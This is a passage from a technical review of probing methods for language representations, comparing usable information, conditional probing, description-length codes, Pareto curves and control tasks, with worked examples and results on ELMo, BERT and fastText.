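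The loss of detail would appear in the reverse score, I_V(U → T | R), which measures what the untrained encoder adds to the trained one. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use such a pair of scores to compare any two representations, and count them as equivalent for a task and a probe family only if both scores are zero. They also show that two representations can differ for a restricted probe family and be equivalent for a more powerful one.

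The proposal has three problems. The result would depend on the random weights, so the experimenter would need to draw them several times. A probe could also use U to interpret R, and the score would then include information that is not usable from either vector alone. If the untrained encoder's word vectors were random too, the scores for upper layers would include whatever training had put into the word vectors. Hewitt and colleagues' definitions allow several baselines at once, so an experimenter could avoid this last problem by conditioning on both the trained embeddings and U.

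### Fitting errors and the cost of learning

The guarantee against negative scores applies to the best probes in a family, but training may not find them. If the baseline probe fits badly, the representation can seem to add information when it adds none.

Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested whether routing signals, which describe how an image's data passed through an image classifier, help predict whether the classifier was right, beyond what its stated confidence predicts. To create a case where routing had nothing to add, they replaced the real record of right and wrong classifications with random labels whose probabilities depended only on confidence. They then compared a probe on confidence and zeros with a probe on confidence and routing, which is the same design as conditional probing.

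Linear probes showed no gain in any of 600 tests, but probes with a hidden layer showed a gain in 308 tests. The cause was a common software setting that keeps the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, although the researchers scored the probes by cross-entropy. This setting selected the baseline probe after an average of 18 rounds of training, when its cross-entropy was still poor. Selecting by cross-entropy from the same training runs reduced the false gains from 50 in 120 tests to none.

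The selected baseline probe had lost about 0.038 bits in this way, nearly as much as the 0.044-bit difference between the two methods on RoBERTa's last layer. This does not undermine the RoBERTa result, because Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and adjusted their training by validation loss. But a conditional gain of a few hundredths of a bit from a more flexible probe needs a test with uninformative inputs. The corrected comparison also missed a true signal worth about 0.007 bits, which Liang and colleagues had added, in all 20 trials in each of two settings.

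Even with perfect fitting, usable information doesn't measure how hard the probe was to learn. V-entropy depends only on the best function in the family, so a representation whose probe needs a thousand labelled words can score the same as one whose probe needs a million. Usable information can therefore miss an advantage that appears only when labels are scarce, such as the advantage of Zhang and Bowman's skip-thought encoder over their untrained encoder.

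It also treats every function in the family equally. A linear probe that relies on a few entries of the vector gets the same score as one that needs thousands of finely tuned weights, if they predict equally well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure sample efficiency, and suggest combining conditional probing with Voita and Titov's description length. An experimenter would still train one probe with the representation and one without it, but would compare the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe.

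## Description length and Pareto curves: scoring the effort a probe needs

Usable information doesn't measure how hard a probe is to learn, but Voita and Titov include that difficulty in their score. They argue that the problem with probing is the use of accuracy as the measure, and that the manual tuning in earlier comparisons only worked around it. Voita (2020) adds in a blog post that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not be a reasonable choice for other tasks. If the score counted effort, researchers wouldn't need to search for a selective probe.

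### Sending tags to someone who has only the vectors

Suppose Alice has a text's vectors and tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If she treats all *K* possible tags as equally likely, each tag takes log₂ *K* bits. The Penn Treebank has 45 tags, so that is about 5.5 bits per word, or just over 5 million bits for the training text.

If Alice and Bob both had the probe, Alice could use short codes for the tags it predicts, and the number of bits she sends would fall to the probe's cross-entropy summed over the text. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and sending it naively would take far more bits than it saves. Hewitt and Liang's default probe with two hidden layers has about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, about 13 times as many as sending the tags without any probe. Voita and Titov therefore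 use two ways of accounting for the probe that require fewer bits.

The variational code sends the weights, but only as precisely as necessary. Between −1 and 1, giving a weight to the nearest thousandth takes about 11 bits, while giving it to the nearest tenth takes about 4. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for those that need not be. The length of the message is

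variational code = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ) ].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from the prior, is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the tags, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, so a weight is worth keeping only if it saves more bits on the tags than it takes to encode. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours zeros, which lets training remove whole units from the probe.

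The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of *t*₁ tags without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, using the same learning algorithm and random seed, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags:

online code = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The table works through an invented text of 800 words with four possible tags, for two representations.

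| Words sent | Words used to train the probe | Representation A: bits per tag | Cost | Representation B: bits per tag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 900 |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 800 words reaches 0.2 bits per tag with either representation, so that the final probes alone show no difference. Their cross-entropy accounts for 160 bits of each message, and Voita and Titov treat the remaining 340 bits for A and 740 for B as the description length of the probe. In the published version of their paper, they equate this length with the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues had called for but not measured. Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information also tracks a learner as it sees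 more data.

The online code is easier to use, since it needs only an ordinary probe trained on increasing amounts of data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that it also suits neural networks because it has no explicit penalty for complexity, and a network's number of weights may not reflect its effective complexity. The variational code requires a different kind of probe and longer training, but it shows which parts of the probe were needed.

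### Random labels take more bits

The table shows Voita and Titov's tagging results with the default two-layer probe, on ELMo's embedding layer and the first layer above it. Each pair lists the result for the real task, then the result for the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
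| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |

On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels take 267 kilobits to send and the real tags take 163. Pruning also left the probe for random labels larger, with about seven times as many weights. Both probes started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 of them, and the probe for random labels kept 214 and 137.

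Voita and Titov's claim that the control task's codes are at least twice as long holds for the contextual layer, where the ratio is more than five, but not for the embedding layer, where it is 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the size of the probe. The random labels had the longer code with all ten probes, whose hidden layers ranged from 50 to 1,000 units, including the eight that were more accurate on random labels.

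This solves the problem that made selectivity negative for word vectors. However, the control task's longer code is partly due to the labels. Because the random labels are independent, no code can, on average, send them in fewer bits than their entropy. A text with 40,000 word types and 4 bits of entropy per label would need at least 160 kilobits, whatever the representation. A longer code for the control task therefore confirms that the real tags are more regular than random labels, but it does not establish that the network created those regularities, since the "-ly" rule for adverbs also takes few bits to send even if only the probe learned it.

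### A trained and a partly random ELMo

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a partly random version that keeps the trained embedding layer, using a larger body of text and seven tasks. These include labelling phrases, finding the role a phrase plays in an event (semantic roles), and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). The table gives results for the first layer above the embeddings. Code lengths are in kilobits, in the order embedding layer, trained layer, random layer.

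| Task | Accuracy: trained / random | Variational code | Random layer's share of the gain | Online code | Random layer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 483 / 209 / 273 | 59% | 462 / 192 / 294 | 41% |
| Phrase labels | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,181 / 603 / 877 | 36% | 1,149 / 570 / 1,081 | 6% |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 158 / 80 / 103 | 54% | 175 / 74 / 106 | 47% |
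| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40 / 27 / 34 | 36% | 40 / 27 / 35 | 30% |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 411 / 228 / 306 | 42% | 381 / 212 / 365 | 5% |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 57.4 / 50.3 / 54.5 | 36% | 60 / 51 / 65 | Below zero |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 11.5 / 8.0 / 9.7 | 43% | 15.9 / 8.8 / 11.8 | 43% |

For part-of-speech tagging, the trained layer is only 2.1 points more accurate than the random one, but random weights lengthen the variational code by 31% and the online code by 53%. Some of this contrast comes from reporting accuracy instead of error rate. The error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%, so the random layer makes almost twice as many errors.

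They also claim that a random network gains at most half as much from context as a trained one. The two "share of the gain" columns give the random network's share in terms of their own measure, compression, which is the length of the code without a probe divided by the length with one. For part of speech under the variational code, compression rises from 23.4 on the embedding layer to 54.0 on the trained layer and 41.4 on the random one. The random layer gains 18.0 points to the trained layer's 30.6, or 59%. The claim holds for part of speech under the online code, but under the variational code it fails for both part of speech and dependency labels.

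Compression is also the measure more favorable to the claim. On part of speech, the random layer saves 77% as many kilobits as the trained layer under the variational code and 62% as many under the online code, so the claim fails under both.

The two codes usually rank representations the same way, but not always. On coreference, the variational code gives 56.8 kilobits for the second layer of trained ELMo and 54.3 for the random second layer, so a researcher who used only this code could conclude that training had made the layer worse. The online code reverses the order, with 55 kilobits for the trained layer and 65 for the random one, and accuracy is also higher for the trained layer, at 92.2% against 90.4%. On the first layer, the codes also give different results on whether random mixing of context helps with coreference.

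These experiments show that description length still needs a baseline. A score of 209 kilobits is hard to interpret without the scores for the embedding layer (483) and a random layer (273). However, the measure can replace the search for a probe that makes the difference from the baseline visible.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's errors and its complexity into one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues prefer to measure the two separately, so they train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form the Pareto frontier. If one representation's frontier lies above another's at every level of complexity, that representation is better no matter how much a researcher values simplicity.

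They summarise a frontier by its hypervolume, which here is the area beneath it. On a complexity scale from 0 to 1, if one probe has a complexity of 0.2 and an accuracy of 70%, and another has 0.5 and 90%, the area is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.66. A third probe with a complexity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 85% would add no area, since the second is both simpler and more accurate.

They measure complexity in four ways. For linear probes, they use either the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which reflects both the matrix's size and its rank. For probes with up to five hidden layers, they measure how accurately the same kind of probe can memorise shuffled labels in its training text. For the fourth measure, they also shuffle the words of each sentence.

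The table gives hypervolumes for multilingual BERT and fastText, in that order. The first three columns are for part-of-speech tagging.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels | Parsing, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
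| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

On tagging, BERT has little or no advantage over word vectors that ignore context. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a lookup table already tags 72% to 87% of words correctly in the languages they tested. They recommend full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence. On that task, BERT does clearly better than the word vectors in English, Basque and Finnish and slightly better in Turkish, but not in Marathi.

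Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues base their argument against choosing probes by simplicity alone on one-hot vectors, which did best among the simplest probes in all five languages when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. But that measure probably exaggerates the result. They trained the one-hot word vectors together with the probe, so training also produced a table with one learned vector per word. The nuclear norm covers only the probe's own matrix and leaves out that table, which a description length would have had to include.

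### Choices that remain

Both methods still require the experimenter to decide what counts as simple. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that anyone can "hack" the prior behind a description length. If Alice and Bob agreed on a prior that gave one elaborate tagger a probability of 1/2, sending that tagger would take only 1 bit. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also notes that the variational code depends strongly on the prior. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but its learning algorithm plays a similar role, since a probe that started from a pretrained tagger would have a very short code.

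Voita and Titov reply that the conclusions hardly change in practice. Across their ten probes, the variational code for real tags on the embedding layer stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits. The code for random labels ranged more widely, from 254 to 336 kilobits. The online code for random labels was longest for the smallest probes, which could not fit the labels well, so a longer code does not always mean a bigger probe. The experiment is good evidence that probe width matters little, but weaker evidence about the choice of probe family or prior, because every probe had at least one hidden layer and the prior never changed.

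Pareto probing is more exposed to this objection. In Basque and Finnish, fastText beats BERT when complexity is measured by nuclear norm but loses when it is measured by rank, although the probes are linear in both cases. The nuclear norm also has no upper limit, so the area beneath the frontier depends on where the experimenter stops. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues stopped at 400 for tagging. They advise publishing the curves with the hypervolumes, so that readers can at least see where one representation overtakes another. For tagging, BERT comes out ahead in English and fastText in Turkish under every choice.

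In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for Turkish. They score a representation by its evidence, which is the probability a probe gives to all the labels, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a code length, so the method is closely related to description length. For each representation, they choose the best probe from linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. For most word-level tasks, the best probe on trained vectors was not linear, which suggests that comparing every representation with one fixed probe can mislead.

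In 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found random vectors better than trained ones. But their test was easier than Zhang and Bowman's, because their random vectors were pure noise or only identified the word, while Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder also carries context.

A small change in what counts as part of the probe can also make it look far simpler. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, built a probe by switching off some of BERT's own weights and training a small classifier on the output. They report high tagging accuracy with 72 bits, while an ordinary probe's accuracy falls sharply at about 20,000 bits. The 72 bits record which of BERT's 72 weight matrices to keep, but they exclude the classifier's more than 10,000 trained weights. The ordinary probes in the comparison have the same kind of classifier, so the ranking may be fair, but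 72 bits understates the probe's full complexity.

Description length also fails to separate some networks. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, an encoder trained for translation, and found that many versions of differing quality had indistinguishable code lengths, although better versions tended to have shorter codes overall. The method also requires labels from a fixed set of categories, which rules out probes that predict distances in a parse tree.

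The choice of how much data to give the probe is harder to avoid. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Accuracy corresponds to one point on this curve, and the length of the online code corresponds to the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. The curves for two representations can cross, so a larger dataset can reverse their ranking. In one of their examples, one representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is raw data from which a probe can eventually learn to predict the label exactly. The noisy copy has the shorter code until the dataset is large enough, and then the raw data does.

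The same thing happened on ELMo. With 461 examples, the embedding layer had a shorter code for part of speech than the first contextual layer, but with 474,838 examples its code was 76% longer than the contextual layer's. Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss and either counting only the loss above it or counting the examples needed to reach it. At a target of 0.1, the first contextual layer needed about 238,000 examples, and the embedding layer had not reached the target with twice as many. Once a probe reaches the target, more data no longer changes the result, but the experimenter has to choose the target.

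## Whether the baselines agree on the same data

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that two of the rival baselines, control tasks and control functions, are equivalent because their errors are identical apart from irrelevant terms. If they are right, it matters little which of the two a researcher chooses. The claim is surprising because a control task changes the labels, while a control function changes the vectors.

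### Deriving the two errors

Let T be a word's real tag, Z the random label that the control task gives it, and R its vector. With D for the probe's divergence, the usual formula for cross-entropy gives one line for each task:

real tags: H(T) − I(T; R) + D_real

random labels: H(Z) − I(Z; R) + D_control

Zhu and Rudzicz measure selectivity in bits instead of accuracy, by subtracting the first line from the second:

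selectivity in bits = I(T; R) − D_real + D_control + [H(Z) − H(T) − I(Z; R)].

They then assume that the random labels are independent of the vectors. This makes I(Z; R) zero and the bracket a constant, so selectivity in bits equals the mutual information I(T; R) minus an error:

Δ_h = D_real − D_control + constant.

The estimated gain from a control function has the error

Δ_p = D_real − D_word,

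where D_word is the divergence of the probe trained on the simplified vectors. Both errors subtract a control probe's divergence from the main probe's.

Finally, suppose both controls are perfectly random, so that the labels in one and the vectors in the other are unrelated to anything else. Neither control probe can then learn more than how common each label is, and D_control and D_word depend only on those frequencies. With the same settings for the main probe, the two errors differ by terms that don't depend on the representation.

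*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training language models with random rewards, makes a more cautious claim, that the errors are closely related and become equivalent under idealised assumptions about randomisation. The original control task and control functions do not meet those assumptions.

### Where the assumptions fail

This argument follows from both sides' definitions, though it appears in neither side's papers. If random labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could do better on new text than always guessing the most common label. Yet even the linear probe on ELMo gets 71.2% of the random labels right.

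The random labels are independent of the vectors only until the experimenter draws them. After that, each word keeps its label. If every vector is unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, the vector identifies the word and therefore its label, so I(Z; R) equals its maximum, H(Z), instead of zero.

The formula for Δ_h still holds after this correction, because the bracket becomes −H(T), which is also a constant. But the claim that the control probes are irrelevant no longer holds, because the cross-entropy on the control task is now H(Z) − H(Z) + D_control = D_control. Zhu and Rudzicz set this term aside, but it is the entire control score. It measures how badly the probe memorises, which is what the control task is meant to measure.

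The other assumption also fails, because the control functions Pimentel and colleagues use preserve the word's identity, and knowing the word removes most of the uncertainty about its tag.

An invented example shows how the two criteria can rank probes differently. A linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.12 bits on real tags, 1.60 on random labels and 0.35 when it predicts real tags from word vectors. The corresponding figures for a deep probe are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.34. The linear probe has much higher selectivity, at 1.48 bits to 0.30, but the deep probe has a slightly higher gain, at 0.24 bits to 0.23.

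Perfectly random controls would make the criteria agree, but would also make both pointless. Each control probe would score about the same whatever its design, so each criterion would be a constant minus the cross-entropy on the real tags. Both would then choose the probe that does best on the real task, which is the rule that Pimentel and colleagues had recommended and that Zhu and Rudzicz call insufficient.

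### Correlations of 0.09 to 0.16

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the claim experimentally. They trained probes on multilingual BERT to predict parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, using over 10,000 combinations of settings such as depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They ranked the probes once by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and once by gain, measured in cross-entropy. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

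These correlations are low, and squaring them shows that one ranking accounts for only about 1% to 3% of the variation in the other. Zhu and Rudzicz still say that the criteria highly agree, because the correlations are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. Selectivity in accuracy correlates with selectivity in bits at 0.06 to 0.13, and the two versions of the gain correlate at 0.13 to 0.18.

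Switching from accuracy to cross-entropy seems to change the ranking almost completely, so an experiment that makes this switch cannot show whether the controls agree. The derivation's prediction is about selectivity and gain when both are measured in bits, but the paper gives correlations for three other pairs.

The two criteria agree loosely that a little weight decay helps and that stopping before about 24,000 training steps can hurt. Smaller probes usually do better, but without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of about 40 units beat the linear ones. On ELMo, by contrast, the linear probe was by far the most selective, so a researcher can't assume that the best probe for one network will be the best for another, even under the same criterion.

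### What it can mean for the probe to have learned the task

The same formula limits how far Zhu and Rudzicz can defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. Low divergence cannot produce a low cross-entropy by itself, so it is not really an alternative to high mutual information as a cause. If the vectors hold no information about the tags, even a probe with zero divergence has a cross-entropy no lower than the entropy of the tags.

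"The probe learned it" therefore cannot mean that the representation lacked the information. Any remaining distinction between what a representation encodes and what a probe learns must concern how accessible the information is, though this is also an inference from the formula. A perfect probe would do equally well on vectors that group nouns together and on vectors that scatter words at random, but with limited data or a limited probe family, the scattered vectors leave a larger divergence. So the divergence depends on both the representation and the probe, and attributing it to the probe alone hides the difference that researchers want to measure.

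### Control accuracy also measures the representation

Control accuracy has the same property. When Li and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, control accuracy fell for all three of their methods, including from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe.

In Hewitt and Liang's data, the untrained network has the higher control accuracy. They give accuracy and selectivity for ELMo's two contextual layers and for an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's trained word vectors. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy recovers the control accuracies, in percent:

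| Representation | Tagging, linear probe | Tagging, one hidden layer | Edges, bilinear probe | Edges, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 75.7 | 95.5 | 84.2 | 95.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 71.2 | 92.8 | 83.0 | 93.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 65.2 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 88.1 |

The order is the same in every column. The conflict with GPT-2 likely arises because the experiments randomised different parts of the model. Li and colleagues reset the whole network, while Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors and passed them through a random layer that preserves word identity well. The amount of probe training also differed, with Li and colleagues training theirs for only one pass through the data. In effect, the control task is itself a probing experiment for word identity.

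Voita and Titov's code lengths lead to the same conclusion. Sending the random labels takes 267 kilobits with ELMo's embedding layer, 470 with layer 1 and 612 with layer 2. The labels and the probe's starting design are the same each time, so the increase must come from the vectors.

A low control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe memorises poorly or that the vectors make words hard to identify, and selectivity rises in either case. Selectivity can also be positive for a method that ignores its input. In Li and colleagues' data, always guessing the most common label scores 12.6% on the real tags and 6.6% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 6.0. On the reset GPT-2, none of the three methods reached 6.0. Prompting came closest, with 5.5, because it had learned little more than the most common label.

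In more recent data, an untrained network passed one control and failed another. Sun and Kazakov shuffled the labels in their tool-call experiment 500 times, and the best probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.565. A probe given the states of an untrained Qwen3-32B and the positions of the calls scored 0.738, well above that. But a probe given only the positions scored 0.792, so adding the untrained states made the predictions worse. The comparison with shuffled labels suggests that the probe found something real, but it cannot separate the states from the positions, because shuffling destroys the labels' connection with both.

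### Which ELMo layer better represents part of speech

Several groups have compared ELMo's two contextual layers using different measures, so these layers are the best available test of whether the choice of baseline matters. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from layer 1. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this but found much higher selectivity on layer 2, and asked which layer better represents part of speech.

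The table combines their results with those of Voita and Titov and of Hewitt and colleagues. Accuracy is in percent, selectivity in percentage points, code length in kilobits and usable information in bits. A shorter code for the real tags is better. The extra code for random labels is the code length for random labels minus the code length for real tags, so it is a version of selectivity in bits.

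| Measure | Data | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Untrained network | Layer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | Linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 1 |
| Selectivity | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | Linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 20.6 | 2 |
| Selectivity | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | One hidden layer | 4.5 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
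| Variational code, real tags | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | Two hidden layers | 85 | 103 | – | 1 |
| Extra code for random labels | Penn Treebank, 45 tags | Two hidden layers | 385 | 509 | – | 2 |
| Usable information, by subtraction | OntoNotes, 17 tags | Linear | 0.20 | 0.16 | – | 1 |
| Usable information, by conditioning | OntoNotes, 17 tags | Linear | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | 1 |
| Mutual information | Any | Unlimited | Equal in theory | Equal in theory | Equal in theory | Neither |

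The sizes of the differences can't be compared across all the rows. OntoNotes is a different collection of annotated English text from the Penn Treebank, and the 17 coarse tags leave less to predict than the Penn Treebank's 45. Code lengths are measured on the training text and accuracies on development data. The probes range from linear models to networks with two hidden layers. But selectivity and accuracy come from the same experiment, as do the two rows on code length and the two on usable information, so the comparisons within each pair are sound.

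The dataset and tagset probably don't explain the preference for layer 1 either. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on a larger dataset with 48 tags, the code for layer 2 was again about a fifth longer than the code for layer 1 (252 versus 209 kilobits).

#### Why selectivity reverses the order

Subtracting the same baseline from every layer's score cannot change which layer comes first. Layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, and subtracting the untrained network's 96.3 from both leaves that gap unchanged. Baselined probing likewise subtracts the same word-vector score from each layer. Such a baseline can only change which layers count as encoding the property. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that only BERT's middle layers passed the comparison with randomised copies, but it warns against concluding that the other layers lack information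 about part of speech.

Each layer has its own control accuracy, so the baseline changes from layer to layer. Moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers the linear probe's accuracy by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on random labels, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Layer 2 is more selective because the probe is worse at identifying words from it, even though the probe is also slightly worse at tagging them.

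A representation that contained only the correct part-of-speech tag would have very high selectivity, because a probe could not distinguish one noun from another and so could not memorise their random labels. Adding a separate set of numbers that identified the word would let a linear probe memorise those labels, and selectivity would fall to almost nothing. The probe would still tag perfectly, and part of speech would be exactly as easy to read as before. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by discarding word identity. Selectivity is a reasonable measure if the question is how abstract a layer is, but a higher value isn't evidence that part of speech is easier to read there.

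Hewitt and Liang stress that the difference in selectivity is much larger than the difference in accuracy. This is partly because accuracy on the real tags has little room to vary. With the linear probe, errors rise from 2.8% to 3.4% between the layers on the real tags and from 28.8% to 34.8% on the random labels, a relative increase of about 21% in both cases. With the one-hidden-layer probe, the relative increase is 11% on the real tags and 64% on the random labels, so the loss of word identity is the larger change there.

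Subtracting the control score reverses the ranking of the two layers in code length as well as in accuracy. On the same data with the same starting probe, layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the larger difference between random and real tags. The online code follows the same pattern, with 96 kilobits for real tags at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2, and differences of 419 and 602 kilobits.

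#### How much of layer 1's lead is word identity

Hewitt and Liang suggested that layer 1 may score higher only because it is closer to the word vectors, which makes the word easier to identify. They supported this by comparing layer 2 with the untrained network. Probes on the two have almost the same accuracy, but those on layer 2 are much worse at predicting the random labels, so they must reach that accuracy in some way other than identifying the word.

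Selectivity is the minimum share of words for which the probe gets the tag right while its counterpart gets the random label wrong. On layer 2, the linear probe tags 96.6% of words correctly and its counterpart reproduces 65.2% of the random labels, so this share is at least 31.4%. For the untrained network, the minimum is 20.6%. This is evidence that the two probes work differently, but not proof, because a real tag is easier to learn than a random label.

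Conditional probing tests the suggestion more directly, by giving the probe the word vector along with each layer. If word identity were the only reason for layer 1's lead, the lead should disappear. Hewitt and colleagues found that it shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 with the coarse tags, and from 0.04 to 0.01 with the finer English tags. So word identity explains about half or more of the lead, and a linear probe still seems to get slightly more from layer 1. The figures are rounded to two decimals, so the remaining lead on the finer tags could be from almost zero to 0.02 bits.

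#### What happens with stronger probes

If ELMo's vectors are unique, mutual information is the same for both layers and for the untrained network. No experiment can use an unlimited probe, but the gap should narrow as probes become more powerful.

Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's with a linear probe and 0.3 points higher with one hidden layer. Voita and Titov found that with two hidden layers, the order depended on the random seed. One seed gave 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, and another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths clearly separated the layers with all five seeds they tried.

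They add that tuning a probe with the control task does not solve the problem, because the accuracies remain close, at 97.3% and 97.0%. Those two figures come from Hewitt and Liang's default probe with 1,000 hidden units, so they do not show how a tuned probe would perform.

With one hidden layer, layer 2 scores 0.1 points below the untrained network, or about 40 words out of 40,117. At face value, this would mean that training added nothing to layer 2. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the probe was too weak and that a more complex one is needed to avoid misreading the network. (They describe the comparison as one with ELMo's word vectors, but it is with the untrained network that reads them.) The data suggest the opposite, since layer 2 leads by 0.3 points with the simpler linear probe. If their theory is right, a better probe would bring the two scores even closer together. They concede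 that the linear result may show that the information is more accessible in ELMo, which is what matters for this comparison.

#### Properties other than part of speech

For syntax, the measures mostly agree. Hewitt and Liang say that layer 2 gives higher selectivity than layer 1 for both of their tasks and with every probe, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges is an exception. It is both more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2) and more accurate there (89.7% against 84.5%). With the one-hidden-layer probe, the two measures do rank the layers differently. Accuracy is higher on layer 1, but selectivity is higher on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0).

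For dependency edge labels, layer 1 leads by 0.18 bits of usable information when the baseline is subtracted and by 0.13 bits when it is conditioned on. Its code is also shorter, at 80 kilobits compared with 94. Most of layer 1's advantage remains when the probe also has the word vectors, so easier access to word identity is a poor explanation for it.

The measures agree less on tasks that involve meaning. Voita and Titov state that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks. This is true of the variational code, but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and on relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8). Accuracy is also higher for layer 2 on both tasks. These differences are too small to show which layer is better, and a researcher who reported only one of the codes would not have known that the order was in doubt.

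### Which disagreements are real

Some disagreements between measures come only from a change in the data. In Garg's simulated studies, for example, the conditional gain fell but its share of the available gain did not. A change in the data can't explain the disagreement in the ELMo results, because in each experiment both layers represent the same words with the same tags.

Accuracy and selectivity show a real disagreement, both within one experiment and in the code lengths, because they measure different things. Layer 1 is better for reading tags with a simple probe, while layer 2 separates the tag more fully from the word's identity. Subtraction and conditioning also show a real but smaller disagreement about how far layer 1 is ahead. The apparent tie between layer 2 and the untrained network, by contrast, depends on the choice of probe and a difference of about 40 words.

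No one has yet run all these measures on a single set of probes. To isolate the cause of the disagreement, an experimenter could fix the treebank, tagset, data split and probe family, and train each probe with several seeds on both contextual layers and on several untrained networks. The key step would be to repeat the control task with ELMo's word vector attached to every representation. Every probe could then identify the word equally well, so control accuracy should be nearly the same for all of them. If access to word identity is the only reason that selectivity is higher for layer 2, that difference should disappear, and selectivity should rank the layers as conditional probing does. If selectivity were still higher for layer 2, access to word identity would not fully explain the difference.

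The experimenter could also use the same probes to find where layer 1's advantage lies, by scoring them separately on words that always have one tag in the training text, words like "blind" that have several, and words that never appear there. If layer 1 led only on the words with one tag, its advantage would come from easier access to word identity. If it led on the ambiguous words, whose tags cannot be determined from the word alone, that would mean layer 1 also makes the context easier to use.

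## Which rival explanation a control has to rule out

The main worry about the probes on ELMo was that they might identify each word and memorise its tag. A low score on Hewitt and Liang's control task is evidence only against that shortcut. Most probing studies of 2026 are about other properties, such as whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, and their probes can use other shortcuts.

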